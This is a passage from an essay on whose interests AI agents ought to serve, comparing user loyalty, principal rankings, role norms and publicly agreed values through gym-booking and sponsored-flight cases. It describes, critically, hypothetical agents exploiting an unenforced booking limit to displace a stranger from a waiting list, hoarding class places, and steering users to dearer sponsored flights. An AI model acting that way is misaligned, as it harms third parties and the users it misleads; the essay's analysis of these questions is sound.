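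Companies might object that nobody understands these models well enough to guarantee their loyalty. But much of the duty of loyalty concerns the company's own conduct, which a regulator can check without understanding the model. For example, a regulator can find out whether the company takes commissions from airlines or has told the model to favour them. This is a better reply than the one in The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, which argues that the objection would be a reason not to deploy agents, rather than a reason not to regulate them. That argument is a little hasty, because nobody can guarantee the loyalty of a human adviser either.

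A duty of loyalty doesn't help people who aren't users, though. If the law required an agent to do its best for Bird and nothing more, the stranger on the waiting list would be worse protected than before. Human fiduciaries can't break the law for their clients, but they can lawfully do many things that are unfair to others.

### When many agents want the same thing

A gym might have three evening classes of 20 places each, and 60 members who each want to attend one class and don't mind which. If each member books one place, everyone gets in. But if each member's agent tries to hold a place in all three classes so that the member can choose on the day, the fastest 20 agents take all 60 places and the other 40 members get none. When the 20 members choose, their agents release 40 places, but if that happens an hour before the class, many will stay empty.

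No agent in this story has done anything its user would object to, and no user has broken a law. Holding three places helps each user whatever the other members do, yet nearly everyone would be better off if nobody did it. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and aligning each agent more closely with its own user won't solve it. People could always have done this by hand, but few bothered because making and cancelling bookings is a chore. Agents do the chore for them, so it no longer holds people back. Agents also give an advantage to people who can afford faster ones.

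The gym can solve the problem by limiting each member to one booking at a time. But Bird's gym already had a limit on early bookings that its software didn't enforce. Until every small business has secure software, such limits will work only if agents respect rules they could evade.

### Following the user within the law

The simplest way to settle these conflicts is for agents to do whatever their users want unless it is illegal. This respects users' freedom, is fairly predictable, and lets elected legislatures rather than technology companies set the limits. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues say a plausible starting point is to forbid agents from doing anything their users could not legally do themselves.

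But lawmakers have been able to leave much unregulated because people are slow, easily bored and afraid of looking bad. Booking three classes or phoning every restaurant in town is legal, and neither matters much unless a million agents do it at once. The law also often depends on what a person knew, as in the gym case, so if an agent exploited a flaw without telling its user, the user might be innocent and the victim might have no remedy.

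Supporters of this rule can reply that legislatures should update the law, rather than leave private companies to set moral rules for everyone. They are right that legislatures should decide, but new laws often take years, and agents are already making bookings. The law therefore works better as a minimum standard for agents than as the only one.

### Ranking the principals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave, and both rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build products on the model, then those of users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to such businesses, then to users, though the order isn't strict. Web pages and emails that the agent reads have no authority of their own.

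Ranking whose preferences take priority settles many disputes without moral philosophy. For example, if a customer asks a bank's agent for someone else's account details, the agent follows the bank's rules. Businesses can therefore build products on a model and rely on it to follow their rules when customers object.

One problem with the ranking is that it puts the user below the companies with a commercial stake. In the flight experiment, the company's instructions favoured the airlines, so a model that strictly obeyed them would have recommended the expensive flight every time. The ranking also leaves out the stranger on the waiting list.

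Anthropic partly answers this with exceptions to the ranking. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests, and Claude should still be considerate to people who aren't its principals. These exceptions are sensible, but the difficult cases now depend on them rather than on the ranking. Someone still has to judge whether recommending a flight at nearly twice the price goes against a user's *basic* interests or is just ordinary salesmanship.

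### Following the norms of the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for alignment because people construct them from values, norms and reasons. A preference is therefore only evidence of what matters to someone. Many preferences also depend on other people, as when a parent wants what is good for a child.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers don't really align models with preferences, even when they claim to. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally enjoy, so the model learns an approximation of a standard. The researchers want developers to admit this and openly choose a standard that fits the system's role. For a general assistant, it would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that recognizes it doesn't know everything the user wants and respects the values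 of both the user and other people.

Role norms fit the gym case well. A good human assistant wouldn't cross a rival's name off a list, and wouldn't need to calculate what the place was worth to the rival. They also resemble the implied terms that, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, keep a human mover from knocking over a vase.

But people disagree about what a role requires. Most expect a defence lawyer to be far more partial than a receptionist, and nobody has settled which of them a shopping agent should resemble. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on diagnosis, although both accept principles such as patient autonomy. Existing norms can also be unjust, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves stress. They answer that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant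 is, which is reasonable but makes their proposal depend on some form of public agreement.

### Following publicly agreed values

One way to take everyone into account is to add up what everyone wants. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if every person and the agent meet certain conditions of rationality, and the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the agent must maximise a weighted sum

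*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*x*).

Here *U*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of outcome *x* to person *i*, and *w*ᵢ is the weight given to that person's utility. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because people would choose equal weights if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be.

Suppose a place in the class is worth 3 units to Bird and 2 to the stranger who holds it. If the agent is meant to maximize the sum of their preferences, weighted equally, it should take the stranger's place and give it to Bird, because that raises the sum by 1. Most people would object that the place wasn't the agent's to reassign. A utilitarian could reply that waiting lists would collapse if agents behaved like this. That is true, but it is a reason to give agents a rule about queues instead of having them maximize a sum.

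Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject adding up people's utilities, partly because nobody can reliably compare one person's utility with another's. They propose that agents follow standards that everyone affected could accept, such as rules of the road for self-driving cars. Gabriel and colleagues similarly want fair public deliberation to produce the principles that define what counts as disproportionate.

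Different groups could agree on different parts of the values an agent follows. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides values into three levels. The macro level holds universal values, the meso level those of a country or industry, and the micro level those of an organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones. At the gym, honesty might be a macro value, consumer protection a meso one, and the limit on early bookings a micro one. The paper leaves out the values of individuals, but a user's preferences could naturally decide among the options that the three levels allow.

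Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people don't need to agree on what an agent should do where its actions barely affect others. Elsewhere, they propose that it follow rules people *would* agree to if they negotiated, since a few rules are easier to agree on than a ranking of all outcomes. Relying on a hypothetical negotiation weakens the proposal, because somebody at the developer has to imagine it, and public agreement was meant to replace developers' private decisions. Li warns that real deliberation also has a drawback, because it puts the burden on communities to work out and communicate their values, which could favour those that are already well organised.

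Applied to three of the cases, the four approaches would probably give these results:

| Approach | Sponsored flight | Places in three classes | A stranger's place on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| User within the law | Recommends the cheaper flight | Holds all three | Leaves it alone if taking it is clearly illegal |
| Ranking of principals | May recommend the dearer flight | Holds all three unless a higher-ranked rule forbids it | Leaves it alone under the developer's rules |
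| Norms of the role | Recommends the cheaper flight | Probably books one | Leaves it alone |
| Publicly agreed values | Depends on the agreed rules about advertising | Keeps to the agreed limit | Leaves it alone |

These approaches mostly lead to the same answer about the stranger, but to different answers when the harm is smaller or more widely spread. They can also be combined. A ranking helps decide whose instructions count, role norms help fill gaps, and public rules are hard to do without when many agents compete for the same thing.

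### Agents that others refuse to deal with

An agent needs acceptance from the businesses it deals with as well as from its users. To arrange a weekend away, for example, it may have to deal with a train company, a hotel and a restaurant. If each independently has a 20% chance of blocking the agent, the agent can complete the whole errand only about 51% of the time (0.8³). That makes it a poor product for many errands, even if its users love it.

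After OpenClaw became popular in China, the authorities restricted its use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the authorities cited security risks and the misrepresentation of what users intended. An employer could also restrict an agent that pleases its staff but offends customers.

A business that can't tell good agents from bad ones may block them all. If agents keep pushing members off a gym's waiting list, the gym might require everyone to book in person, which would also shut out agents that respect the queue. Registries of trusted providers, such as the one in Warner's bill, could help businesses tell agents apart, but only if being listed depends on how a provider's agents treat other people.

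Businesses may also refuse an agent because it serves its user too well. A shop that sells the top position in its listings loses money if agents look further down, and a shop with high prices has little reason to welcome an agent that compares prices. So an agent that gets blocked has not necessarily wronged anyone. If half the shops block a loyal agent and all of them accept a slightly disloyal one, a user might sensibly choose the disloyal one.
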